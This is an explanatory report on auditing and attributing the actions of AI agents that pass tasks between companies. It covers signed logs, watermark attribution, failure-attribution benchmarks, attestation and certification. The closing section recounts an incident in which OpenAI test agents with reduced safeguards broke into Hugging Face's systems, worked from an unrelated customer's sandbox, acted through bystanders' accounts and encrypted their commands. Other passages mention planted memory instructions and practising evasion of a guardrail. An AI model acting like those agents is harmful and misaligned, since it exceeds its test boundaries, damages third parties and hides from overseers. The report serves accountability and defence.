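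| Authorisation transition | Each change in what an agent may do | The booking agent's authority expires on Friday at 12:00 |
| Action | What happened at the point where the action took effect | The hotel's system receives an order for four nights |

The hotel would record the order its own system received, whatever the booking agent claimed to have sent. An audit store separate from the agent would hold the records. Companies could also use remote attestation as evidence of what software was running, and register important records with a SCITT service.

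A September 2026 revision added another option, in which each company runs its own audit store and sends its records to the other's over the connection their agents already use. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this places more trust in the companies than an independent store would. It would still help Alice, because the employer would hold a copy of the travel company's version from the day of the booking.

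*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines the main candidate format for recording the conversation itself. Each file lists the user messages, model replies, tool calls, tool results and any recorded reasoning. Entries can have timestamps and identifiers that link them to earlier entries, and a signed envelope protects the file. The paper aims to preserve the files' value as evidence when they pass from one holder to the next, and recommends that companies keep them for at least a year.

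Neither format is ready for companies to rely on. Both documents are individual drafts that no IETF working group has adopted, and the field names in the auditing draft are placeholders. Kühlewind and Birkholz posted the first version of the auditing draft, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026), in May. Kühlewind then asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but the IETF declined on 6 July. The current version of the auditing draft expires on 11 March 2027, and the current version of the conversation format is dated 31 August 2026.

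### One trip in three logs

The auditing draft links separate logs with correlation identifiers. Every record of Alice's trip would contain the same trace identifier and a parent identifier that points to the previous event. The three logs might contain these entries.

| Log | Trace | Event | Parent | Time | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | trip-88 | E1 | | 14:01:50 | Sent the handoff |
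| Travel company | trip-88 | T1 | E1 | 14:02:03 | Received the handoff |
| Travel company | trip-88 | T2 | T1 | 14:02:07 | Ordered four nights |
| Hotel | trip-88 | H1 | T2 | 13:59:40 | Confirmed four nights |
| Travel company | trip-88 | T3 | H1 | 14:02:09 | Received the confirmation |

An investigator would search each log for "trip-88" and follow the parents back from T3 to E1, without a central system to join the logs. The identifiers could travel in a web header or inside an access token. The token's signature would protect them from alteration, but a plain header would not. The investigator can therefore use an identifier from a header to find the relevant records, but has to rely on the records themselves for proof.

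If the booking agent started a new trace when it contacted the hotel, the hotel's entry would not lead back to E1. The investigator would have to match the orders by price and time. A company can break the chain unintentionally. In a comment on the auditing proposal, Sweeney asked how a chain should continue when one handoff uses cookies, API keys or a private session token instead of OAuth.

Companies may also want to hide part of the chain, because the hotel can tell from a trace that a larger task exists and may also learn who took part earlier. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a company could replace the list of earlier participants with an opaque identifier before a request leaves its systems. Only that company could then say who the identifier stood for, so an investigator starting from the hotel's log would need the employer's help to trace the request back to Alice.

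The investigator would learn from correlation identifiers that T1 and T2 should exist, but the travel company could still refuse to open its log and produce them. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude.

If the travel company deletes its log, a receipt from a transparency service can still show that the company once registered a record, but it may not show what the record contained. To protect privacy, Kühlewind and Birkholz want companies to be able to register only the hash of a conversation and keep the text themselves. If the travel company had done this, the number of nights would be lost with the text.

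A wrong clock does less damage. The hotel's entry has an earlier time than the order it answers, but the parent identifiers show that H1 happened after T2 and before T3. That puts it between 14:02:07 and 14:02:09 on the travel company's clock, so the hotel's clock is about two and a half minutes behind.

The same method works less well between the employer and the travel company, because the table shows only one message between them. E1 came before T1, but that could still be true if the employer's clock were an hour fast. If Alice had withdrawn her permission that afternoon, the investigator might not be able to tell whether she did it before or after the order. An independent timestamp on both companies' records would help.

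### Countersign the handoff or share a log?

The employer and the travel company disagree about what the employer requested in the handoff message. Under Liu and Yu's design, the employer's runtime could sign that message as an output, and the travel company would then sign a link to the employer's record. If the message was for two nights, the travel company would find it hard to claim later that it was for four.

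A shared log would settle less, because each company could register its own statement, one giving two nights and the other four, and the log would keep both. The log would still have some value if both companies had registered their statements that afternoon, before either knew that Alice would complain.

A shared log prevents backdating better than countersignatures do. Two cooperating companies, or an intruder with both companies' keys, could countersign a handoff record today and date it last week, but they couldn't insert it among last week's log entries if an honest third party ran the log.

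The drawback is that everyone has to accept the same log. BlockA2A, an earlier agent system by Zou and colleagues, stored records on a blockchain. Delays, transaction fees and the need for every participant to share the ledger limited where it could run, so *InterSAGE* uses signed records without a shared ledger. A SCITT service needn't be a blockchain, but both companies still have to trust it, and its operator can tell that an interaction took place even if the service receives only a hash.

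Companies can combine the two methods by countersigning the handoff and registering the hash of the result. For an order like Alice's, countersigning seems the better first step, since it addresses the disputed message directly and leaves each company with evidence it can keep. But if the employer's message did ask for two nights, the number changed somewhere between T1 and T2, and only the travel company has records of what happened there.

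## What can be recovered when records are missing?

Suppose the travel company has deleted its log of Alice's booking. The investigator still has the employer's handoff message, the hotel's copy of the order and the confirmation email that Alice received. The investigator might ask which agent wrote the email or whose mistake led to the four nights. Researchers call both tasks attribution, but the answers can differ. For example, copy 31 may have written the email but only repeated the number from the trip agent, which had asked for four nights by mistake.

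### A signal in the choice of words

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao et al., 2026) proposes a way to identify which agent wrote a text from the text alone, called implicit execution tracing. A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, each time scoring the possible continuations and picking one with a high score. In this scheme, each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the scores. Copy 31's key might favour "near" over "close to" in one place and "room" over "accommodation" in another. The preferences depend on the preceding text, so a reader wouldn't notice a pattern.

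An auditor who holds every agent's key can look for the pattern later.

1. Software calculates how well each piece of the text fits each agent's key.
2. It averages the results over a window of 64 pieces, because a single word reveals almost nothing.
3. It looks for places where the best-fitting key changes, and divides the text there.
4. It credits each segment to the agent whose key fits best.

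Nian and colleagues tested this on teams of four, five and six agents, arranged in chains, stars and trees. The auditor credited 81.8 to 86.7% of the text to the right agent. If the agents had written equal amounts, guessing would have scored 17 to 25%. Two language models that tried to divide the text without keys scored 19 to 32%.

Other methods came closer. Existing watermarks, adapted to give each agent its own key, scored 74 to 84%. A statistical method that compared the wording with a profile of each agent, without any hidden signal, scored 73 to 77%. The new signal therefore improved on wording alone by 5 to 12 percentage points.

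The signal survives some editing, whereas changing one line break in Alice's pasted email would stop a hash from matching. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5%, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. In the editing tests, however, the auditor already knew where each segment began and ended.

The scheme works only if the companies install the keys before anything goes wrong and register them with the auditor. Nian and colleagues assume that the agents cooperate, and they leave forgery out of scope. A dishonest company could write its emails without a key, and a thief with copy 31's key could write text that appears to come from copy 31.

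A tool call is a poor place to hide a watermark. *TRACE* (2026) explains that logs of tool calls keep the structured request but lose most of the wording that would carry a text watermark. An agent often has only one sensible tool to call, so a watermark that changed this choice would damage the task. Some newer schemes mark the agent's behaviour instead. For example, Agent Guide makes an agent favour a secret subset of its high-level options, and a statistical test later detects the preference.

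### Whose mistake was it?

Finding the mistake that caused a failure is difficult even with a complete log. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems into a dataset named Who&When. Three specialists spent 84 hours marking the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

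The specialists were looking for the decisive error in each failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts.

This definition can hide a second agent's mistake, because Zhang and colleagues assume that every step after the corrected one also goes right. If the trip agent garbles the dates and the booking agent then drops the price limit, the trip agent gets all the blame. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same logs but let the later steps follow from the correction. The booking agent might still drop the price limit, in which case correcting the dates would not fix the booking.

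Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models, mainly GPT-4o, could identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step. The models identified the agent most accurately, 53.5% of the time, when given the whole log at once. Their best result for the step was 14.2%, when given the log one step at a time. Both figures are averages over tests that supplied the correct answer to the task and tests that did not.

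Investigators often don't have the correct answer, so the table compares results obtained without it. Zhang and colleagues used logs from teams assembled by an algorithm and from one team carefully built by hand.

| Method | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log at once (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
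| One step at a time (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| EMFA, by Liao and colleagues (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

In 2025, both methods in the table were worse than guessing at finding the step that caused the failure in logs from the assembled teams. EMFA is much better at this. It traces how information passed from step to step, selects up to four suspicious steps, and uses a model to judge which correction would have prevented the failure. The model only predicts how the corrected run would have gone, and nobody reruns the task to test that prediction.

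*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores on the combined logs, at 72.3% for identifying the responsible agent and 52.7% for identifying the step. In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, another agent overlooks a film in it at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. DeFA links the three steps and correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. Newer models account for little of the progress on steps. When Deng and colleagues gave three 2026 models the whole log at once, the models found the right step in only 15 to 18% of cases.

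DeFA scores even higher on part of a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 85.4% for agents and 80.3% for steps. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. Its labels are more certain because the inserted error is known to have changed the outcome. But inserted errors seem easier to find. The whole-log method, which found at most 18% of the steps in the original dataset, found about 70% here. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found cues in Who&When Pro that make its labels easier to predict. The lower scores on natural failures are a better guide to what an investigator could expect.

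### When people disagree about the cause

The human labels used as correct answers for failure attribution are themselves uncertain. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three experienced developers labelled failures independently before discussing them. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that several explanations of one failure can be valid at once, even when they blame different agents.

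A failure may also have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that comes from the interaction of many individually reasonable actions. Better records wouldn't identify a decisive step in such cases, and the failure can only be attributed to the agents as a group.

When it is unclear which step caused a failure, an investigator can name a range of steps instead of just one. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) tests conformal prediction, which uses past cases to choose a range wide enough to contain the error at a set rate, such as 90% of the time. The investigator could then read steps 4 to 9 closely instead of trusting a single guess at step 6. The rate may not hold for failures unlike the past cases.

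### When every agent is called "Agent"

Nian and colleagues removed the agents' names from the Who&When logs, used the hidden signals to restore them, and then asked a model which agent had caused the failure. The model named the right agent in 21.51 to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0 to 4.17% without the restored names.

The figures of about 85% and about 23% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much tracing suffers without identifiers. The first is the share of text credited to the right writer. The second is the share of failures blamed on the right agent after the agents' names were removed. That share was only 33 to 54% with the names intact, so removing them reduced the method's accuracy by between a third and just over half.

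The comparison with 0 to 4.17% also makes the result look better than it is. Every agent in the stripped logs was called "Agent", so a model without the signals had almost no chance of giving the right name. A better comparison is the 29.1% that Zhang and colleagues give for random guessing on logs from the assembled teams, the type of log Nian and colleagues mainly used. By that standard, an auditor with a list of the agents would have done better by picking one at random.

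Another reason for caution is that the scores Nian and colleagues give for the ordinary methods on intact logs match, to two decimal places, those Zhang and colleagues published for GPT-4o. Nian and colleagues say they used Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. If they took the scores from the earlier paper, their comparison mixes two models.

The experiment gives much stronger evidence that we can recover who wrote a passage than that we can recover who was at fault. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues accept that this kind of recovery can't replace good logging, because it can't check whether an agent followed a policy or repair an altered record.

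### Fifty copies and one culprit

Without a log or a hidden signal, the investigator can use probabilistic attribution, which estimates how likely each agent is to have placed the order from clues in behaviour, timing and infrastructure.

The format of the order might match the travel company's software, which would point to the product but not to a particular copy, because all fifty copies behave much alike. The time of the order could rule out copies that were idle. The network address in the hotel's log could lead to a particular server, although many copies may share it. Tang and Saadé point out that agents can move between environments, so an address that identified a copy at one time may not identify it an hour later.

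Exactly one of the fifty copies placed Alice's order. Suppose a classifier combines these clues and flags the copy that placed the order 90% of the time and any other copy 10% of the time.

| | Copies | Chance of a flag | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Innocent | 49 | 10% | 4.9 |
| Total | 50 | | 5.8 |

The classifier would flag 5.8 copies on average, of which only 0.9 are guilty. An investigator who blamed a flagged copy would therefore be right only about 16% of the time (0.9 ÷ 5.8). This rate is low even though the classifier is fairly accurate, because there are 49 innocent copies it could wrongly flag.

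More evidence helps if it is independent. If a second test with the same error rates also flagged the copy, the probability would rise to 62%, and a third flag would raise it to 94%. But two tests that both rely on the server's address would share the same mistake, so they count as one test.

An intruder could also frame copy 12 by imitating the format of its requests and sending the order through its server just after it had received a genuine handoff. All three tests might then flag copy 12, and the calculation would give a 94% probability that it sent the order, even though it was innocent. The calculation uses error rates from cases in which nobody was trying to fool the tests. It also assumes that one of the fifty copies sent the order, which would be false if the intruder had used their own agent.

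### From revoking access to assigning blame

The travel company could reasonably pause all the flagged copies for an afternoon. If there was no false trail, this would stop the copy responsible nine times out of ten and interrupt about five others, which the company could restart the next day. Tang and Saadé recommend treating authorisation as revocable in response to observed behaviour and risk signals. False alarms are tolerable under such a policy when a pause is short and easy to reverse.

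Weak evidence also becomes more useful when combined across many cases. On the hand-built team's logs, the methods tested by Zhang and colleagues often blamed the wrong agent for a particular failure, but all of them correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. If the methods keep blaming the same component, that is a good reason to inspect or repair it, even if nobody can prove that it caused Alice's problem.

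Blaming someone for a particular loss requires stronger evidence. A 16% probability wouldn't justify making a company pay Alice 1,360 euros or disciplining the employee who configured copy 31. Even a 94% probability is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises keeping a person responsible for consequential decisions about cause. That person can use a classifier's ranking to decide where to look first, then check the surviving records.

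In Alice's case, those records may be enough. A countersigned handoff for two nights and a signed order for four would show that the number of nights changed inside the travel company, even if nobody knew which of the fifty copies was responsible.

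## What assurances can travel with an agent, and who can check them?

If the surviving records show that the number of nights changed inside the travel company, Alice's employer will wish it had known more about the booking agent before handing over the task. An assurance consists of a claim, evidence for the claim, and someone who has checked the evidence. A promise on the company's website that the agent keeps to price limits is only a claim, which any company could make. An assurance travels with the agent if a party with no earlier dealings with it, such as the hotel, can confirm the assurance when the order arrives.

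| Claim about | Example | Evidence | Who might check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Copy 31 is running version 3 of the booking agent | A measurement of the code, signed by hardware | A verification service | Whether version 3 works well |
| Behaviour | Version 3 kept to the price limit in 300 test bookings | Signed test results | A testing laboratory | What it does in situations the tests left out |
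| Organisation | The travel company reviews every change to its agents | Documents, interviews, inspections | An auditor | Whether anyone reviewed Wednesday's change |
| Recourse | An insurer will pay for booking errors | An insurance policy | The insurer | How often errors happen |

A claim of one kind doesn't support claims of another kind. For example, an agent with excellent test results may belong to a company that couldn't afford to refund Alice, and a generous policy may cover an agent that gets dates wrong every week.

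### Attester, verifier and relying party

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identity credential while running a compromised model on tampered hardware. Remote attestation addresses this, and the IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* divides the work among three parties. The attester, here the computer that runs copy 31, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy, such as a list of approved versions, and issues a result. The relying party, here the hotel, uses the result to decide whether to accept the order.

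In the passport model, copy 31 gets the verifier's result beforehand and shows it to each hotel. In the background-check model, the hotel receives the evidence and passes it to the verifier. A passport suits an agent that deals with many strangers, because the verifier can be offline when the order arrives. However, the result may be out of date by then. A background check gives a fresher result, but the verifier learns which hotels the agent deals with. The IETF's formats for these results were still drafts in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026).

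Some engineers use "attestation" more loosely. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to the log-in standard, also uses the term for proof of an agent's origin or of its compliance with a policy. A hotel that receives an "attestation" therefore has to find out which claim it supports.

### When the model runs somewhere else

Most companies rent a model over the internet, so the computer they can attest isn't the one that runs the model. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested what attestation can still establish. They wanted customers to be able to confirm that a developer runs the guardrail it advertises. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, replies or tool calls and can block them.

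1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads it into an enclave, an isolated area of a computer.
2. The enclave's platform computes a hash of the program.
3. The developer loads the private agent, whose inputs and replies must pass through the wrapper.
4. For each reply, the platform signs a document containing the program's hash and a hash of the request and reply.
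5. The customer checks the signature, hashes the public copy of the program, and compares the results.

The check caught all 10 attempts to run a modified guardrail, all 100 altered documents and all 100 altered replies. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the replies 25 to 38% slower. Creating the document took another tenth of a second. The enclave's server cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with 1 cent for an ordinary server that could have run the agent.

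The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The attested program determines which service the agent calls and can check that it has reached the genuine one, but it can't measure the model running there. The wrapper also relied on an outside service to detect harmful content, sending text to a hosted copy of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Jin and colleagues leave customers to decide whether they trust those services. For Alice's hotel, such a proof would show that copy 31's wrapper had consulted a named provider, but the provider could have changed the model without the proof revealing it.

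*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a system, Omega, that closes this gap by bringing the model inside. Omega measures the model, any adapters (small add-ons that alter its behaviour), the agent's code and the user's input, and reports these measurements with the result. The travel company could do this only with a model it could run itself. With a rented model, it would need a matching attestation from the provider.

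As with a signature, the hotel can't tell from either arrangement whether the order is sensible, because, as *AI Identity* (2026) observes, attested hardware runs whatever code it receives.

### Test results and component lists

To provide evidence of how the agent behaves, the travel company could pay a laboratory to run 300 test bookings and sign a statement giving the agent's version, the tests, the results and the date. Even if the agent never exceeded the price limit in those tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, using the usual 95% bound of three divided by the number of tests. At 10,000 bookings a month, the agent could make about 100 errors like Alice's each month, even if the test bookings were a fair sample of real ones.

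The company could also send the laboratory a more careful agent than the one it deploys. "Attestable audits", which Jin and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work to theirs, address this problem for models by letting users confirm that the model they are talking to passed the audit.

An agent can also carry a list of its components. Software companies publish such lists, called bills of materials, which give the parts of a program and their versions so that customers can check whether they have a part found to be flawed. The booking agent's list would include its model, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives), its tools and its skills (packages of instructions or code that it loads for particular jobs).

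An agent may pick a skill in the middle of a task, so a list written beforehand can't include skills it first loads later. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem. They ask what minimum record a skill should carry so that an investigator can later assign responsibility, and suggest a signature, a version, its permissions and an Auditability Card. Their scan of six open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, with supply-chain risks in every project. The list's entry for a rented model is also weak evidence, because it is usually a name that the provider can reassign to a new model.

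Nian and colleagues want agent systems to come with a short disclosure called the Auditability Card. The travel company might fill it in like this.

| Question | The travel company's answer |
|---|---|
| Which actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with their full contents and results |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Orders, refusals and approvals, but no handoffs |
| Which rules can software check from the record? | Price and date limits |
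| How far back can an investigator trace responsibility? | To copy 31 and its session |
| What protects the record from changes? | A signed hash chain |
| What happens if logs are missing? | The system can't recover them |

Nian and colleagues want papers and benchmarks to require the card, and want skill libraries to require similar information before publication. Agent frameworks could fill in part of the card automatically. Their sample card, for the Aegis firewall, has much the same strengths and gaps as the travel company's card.

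On its own, the card is an unchecked claim. It would still be useful to Alice's employer, who could see from the fourth answer that the trail would end at copy 31 in a dispute, and could insist on signed handoffs before sending any work. After reading the fifth answer, the employer should also ask who holds the signing key.

### Certified on Monday, changed on Wednesday

Suppose the laboratory tests the booking agent on Monday and issues a certificate valid for 90 days. On Wednesday an employee adds a line to the system prompt telling the agent to favour partner hotels. Alice's order goes out on Thursday with Monday's certificate attached.

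A configuration fingerprint is a hash of the parts that the laboratory tested. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that does a similar check before every run. It compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with the approved versions, and blocks the run if any differ. The new line would change the prompt's hash, so copy 31 wouldn't run. But the check identifies tools by module and function name, so new code under an old name might get through. The check also runs inside the same program as the agent and produces no signed report, so the hotel couldn't confirm the result.

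The hotel would benefit only if the certificate contained Monday's fingerprint and an attested runtime signed the current one with each order. The hotel could then compare the two, but the comparison would reveal only changes to what the runtime measures. The proof-of-guardrail system would not detect this change, because it measures only the wrapper and treats the developer's agent, including its prompt, as a private input.

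An expiry date limits the damage from a change that nobody notices. If an agent is altered two days after certification, a 90-day certificate stays valid for another 88 days, while a weekly one expires in five. But weekly certificates require the laboratory to test the agent every week. If the laboratory saves money by renewing the certificate automatically, without retesting, the new expiry date provides no assurance about the altered agent.

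In a revocation check, the hotel asks the laboratory on Thursday whether the certificate is still valid. The laboratory will say yes unless someone has told it what happened on Wednesday, and the travel company has little reason to do so.

| What happens on Wednesday | Fingerprint | Revocation check |
|---|---|---|
| The company edits the prompt | Catches it | Catches it if someone tells the laboratory |
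| The provider updates the model but keeps its name | Misses it | Catches it if the provider announces the change |
| Copy 31 stores a planted instruction in its memory | Misses it unless the hash covers memory | Misses it until someone notices bad orders |
| The laboratory finds a flaw in its own tests | Misses it, because the agent is the same | Catches it |

The two checks fail in different places, so a hotel would want both, with an expiry date for whatever slips past them.

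Somebody also has to decide which changes call for a new test, because a fingerprint changes just as completely when an employee corrects a spelling mistake as when she tells the agent to favour partners. A companion report on managing the risks of agents, included in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), recommends that model developers announce "material changes", such as further training, that should trigger a new attestation, and that deployers manage the process. People could easily disagree about which changes are "material". Retesting after every change would be safer, but it would discourage the company from fixing small faults.

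Memory is harder to assure because it changes constantly in normal use. The companion report proposes runtime assurance, which means monitoring whether the agent still has the properties that testers confirmed, without relying on the agent's own reports. A hotel that receives one order a year from copy 31 can't do this itself and would depend on the travel company or its cloud provider.

### Does a certificate cover the next agent?

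Even if Alice's employer has had its trip agent thoroughly tested, those tests give the hotel no assurance about the booking agent, which has different software and a different owner. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* acknowledges this limit in its own design, which checks the agent at the start but makes no further check on agents the request later reaches in another organisation.

The trip agent could ask for the booking agent's certificate before the handoff, refuse to deal with an agent that has none, and record which certificate it relied on. The hotel would have an assurance for each agent but none for the pair. Suppose the trip agent sends "maximum 400 euros", meaning the whole stay, and the booking agent takes this as a nightly limit. The booking agent would then accept a room at 340 euros a night. Separate tests had confirmed that the trip agent always sent the right number and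 that the booking agent never went above the number it received. Only someone who tested the two together would have found the error.

According to research cited in the companion report, individually safe agents can form an unsafe system even when nobody attacks it. The report recommends that deployers test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact. This is difficult across companies because firms are reluctant to expose proprietary agents to joint testing. There may also be no time to test a pair of agents together, since the trip agent may have found the booking company only two minutes earlier. Testers could instead certify popular combinations, or certify that each agent follows a shared message format in which "total" and "per night" are separate fields. I think the second option would scale better, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

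### Who certifies, and who pays?

Some certification of agents and their operators has begun. TelecomTV's *What's up with… TM Forum, Etisalat, telco capex* reports that TM Forum, a telecoms industry body, has developed a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification with the consultancy Accenture. It measures a company's maturity, workforce readiness and operational accountability. These mostly describe the organisation, so a phone company could score well while one of its agents misbehaved. TM Forum defines the standards, and Accenture contributes experience in applying them. Anyone relying on the certificate should also ask who inspected the company and who paid for the inspection.

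Entrust, which sells identity technology, runs a pilot programme called the Agentic AI Trust Accelerator for selected customers and partners. According to Biometric Update's *Entrust launches AI agent trust program as ITU develops identity frameworks*, participants will try out designs for agent identity, authorisation and verifiable records of actions. Taking part doesn't certify their agents.

Insurance would support an assurance that users can be compensated for an agent's mistakes. Suppose the travel company buys a policy that covers booking errors. If the insurer accepts Alice's claim, it pays the 960 euros by which the order exceeded her 400-euro budget. An insurer has a stronger motive than a laboratory to look for faults beforehand, because it loses money on a bad agent. But it can also protect itself by narrowing the policy. If the policy covers only the version the insurer examined,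 Wednesday's edit could leave Alice without a payout, so her employer would need to read the exclusions as well as the certificate of cover.

### Identity and trustworthiness

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, set up a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI in July 2026. ITU (2026) distinguishes identity (who is acting) from trustworthiness (whether that actor is reliable). In Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, William Zhang of the World Bank compares a multi-agent system to a party for teenagers, where the host can check every guest at the door but still has to watch what they do together inside.

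Under the group's terms of reference, trust lasts for a limited time and others can withdraw it. ITU wants the group to study what evidence should establish trust in an agent, and what should reduce or end it. This matters because a certificate can become inaccurate after it is issued. The group also plans security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously.

The group can't compel anyone to use them. It issues no binding standards and passes its work to other standards bodies, and AI governance is outside its scope. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November 2026 in Paris, so hotels are unlikely to have a finished scheme soon.

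The Singapore companion report sets out ten principles for agents and is more specific about who should do what. The wider consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The report's principle of traceable identity requires agents to have unique, verifiable identifiers, along with credentials that expire and that they can't transfer. Cloud platforms should tie those credentials to a trusted runtime so that a thief can't use them elsewhere.

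Under the auditability principle, Casper and Mindermann ask developers to log the agent's actions and its reasoning, including rejected plans, whereas Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning out of their recorder. The companion report itself cites research showing that stated reasoning doesn't always match what the model did. It also makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent. In Alice's case, nobody has that role, because her employer and the travel company each coordinate only their own agents.

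### Independent checkers and the paperwork problem

A travel company that tests its own agent can choose easy tests and publish only good results. The companion report therefore wants third-party evaluators to test agents in realistic, changing environments. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* adds that when AI developers run their own safeguards, each sets its own criteria, which makes them hard to compare. Standards can specify what evidence an agent must leave, but somebody else has to decide who inspects it. (Some laws already require audits of AI developers.)

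In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for independent evaluation of frontier models by qualified people with enough access. The United States and China, where most of the developers are based, didn't sign. The legal scholar Federico Fusco also wants evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, evaluate each model in the form the company will deploy, and re-evaluate it after updates or safeguard failures.

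Critics object that certificates reward paperwork. Writing a procedure for reviewing prompts is easier than reviewing them well, and an auditor who examines documents may not notice that the reviews are poor. If the travel company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to examine the company too closely.

The guardrail experiment shows this danger even with evidence much stronger than paperwork. Jin and colleagues could prove that the guardrail had run, but in their tests Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A certificate stating that "a guardrail checks every reply" would have been true, but a customer could have learned little about safety from it. A dishonest developer could also study the open-source guardrail and practise getting past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising the proof as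 proof of safety.

They also doubt that independent auditors are enough, because agents come from many platforms and there is no auditor that everyone trusts. Their hardware proof replaces an auditor only for checking whether the guardrail ran. They leave the harder question of whether the guardrail is good to researchers and others who test such tools in public.

The paperwork objection is therefore a better reason to change what checkers examine than to do without them. A laboratory could make test bookings through an ordinary customer account without telling the travel company when. The company couldn't easily switch to a more careful agent for these bookings, and if its agent booked four nights instead of two, the error would count against the company however good its written procedures were.

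## How well have agents' actions been traced in practice?

In July 2026, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and the company couldn't tell who was running the agents. It had less information than the investigator of Alice's disputed hotel bill, who starts with three companies that all admit to handling the order.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish, using a model Hugging Face could not identify. The agents were OpenAI's, which had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI recognised the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day.

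### A long log with no name in it

By 16 July, Hugging Face already had a log of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions. The agents had worked from an outside sandbox, an isolated computing environment that belonged to an unrelated customer of the cloud company Modal. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox, then matched the entries with records from Hugging Face's own servers.

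*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the later, fuller reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. It includes only the actions the company could recover, so the agents may have taken others.

Early reports described a shorter attack than Hugging Face did later. Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) that it lasted a weekend, which would be 11 and 12 July. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which compares the published accounts, Hugging Face later said that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and that the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half of them.

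Hugging Face used AI models to work through the log. It first tried commercial models, but their safety guardrails couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, and blocked the requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours work that it says usually takes days. The model also helped decipher most of the commands the agents had encrypted.

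Two sets of logs made the reconstruction more believable. The agents controlled the sandbox and could have altered anything stored there, but a false entry would also have had to match Hugging Face's own records.

The log recorded the actions in unusual detail, but it was much less useful for establishing which agent took them and on whose authority. The commands came from a sandbox whose owner had nothing to do with the attack. The agents also kept data on public services and acted through other people's accounts, so most of the names an investigator could find belonged to bystanders.

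OpenAI's network address may have been in Hugging Face's records all along. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that on 10 July Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots coming from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, so traffic from its servers wouldn't have pointed to an attack.

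In its disclosure, Hugging Face considered two explanations for the unknown model. Someone might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards, or might have been running a freely available model that had none. Both guesses were reasonable but wrong, because the model's developer was running it with reduced safeguards as part of a test.

Hugging Face also had to correct what it had published about third parties. The outside sandbox ran a program labelled CyberGym, the name of a public benchmark. According to Dubach, the company clarified on 30 July that an unknown third party had set up and labelled the program, which had a feature that the official CyberGym lacks. An investigator who relied on the label could have blamed the benchmark's developers for a program they didn't run. The correction also said that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test, and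 Modal said that nobody had compromised its platform.

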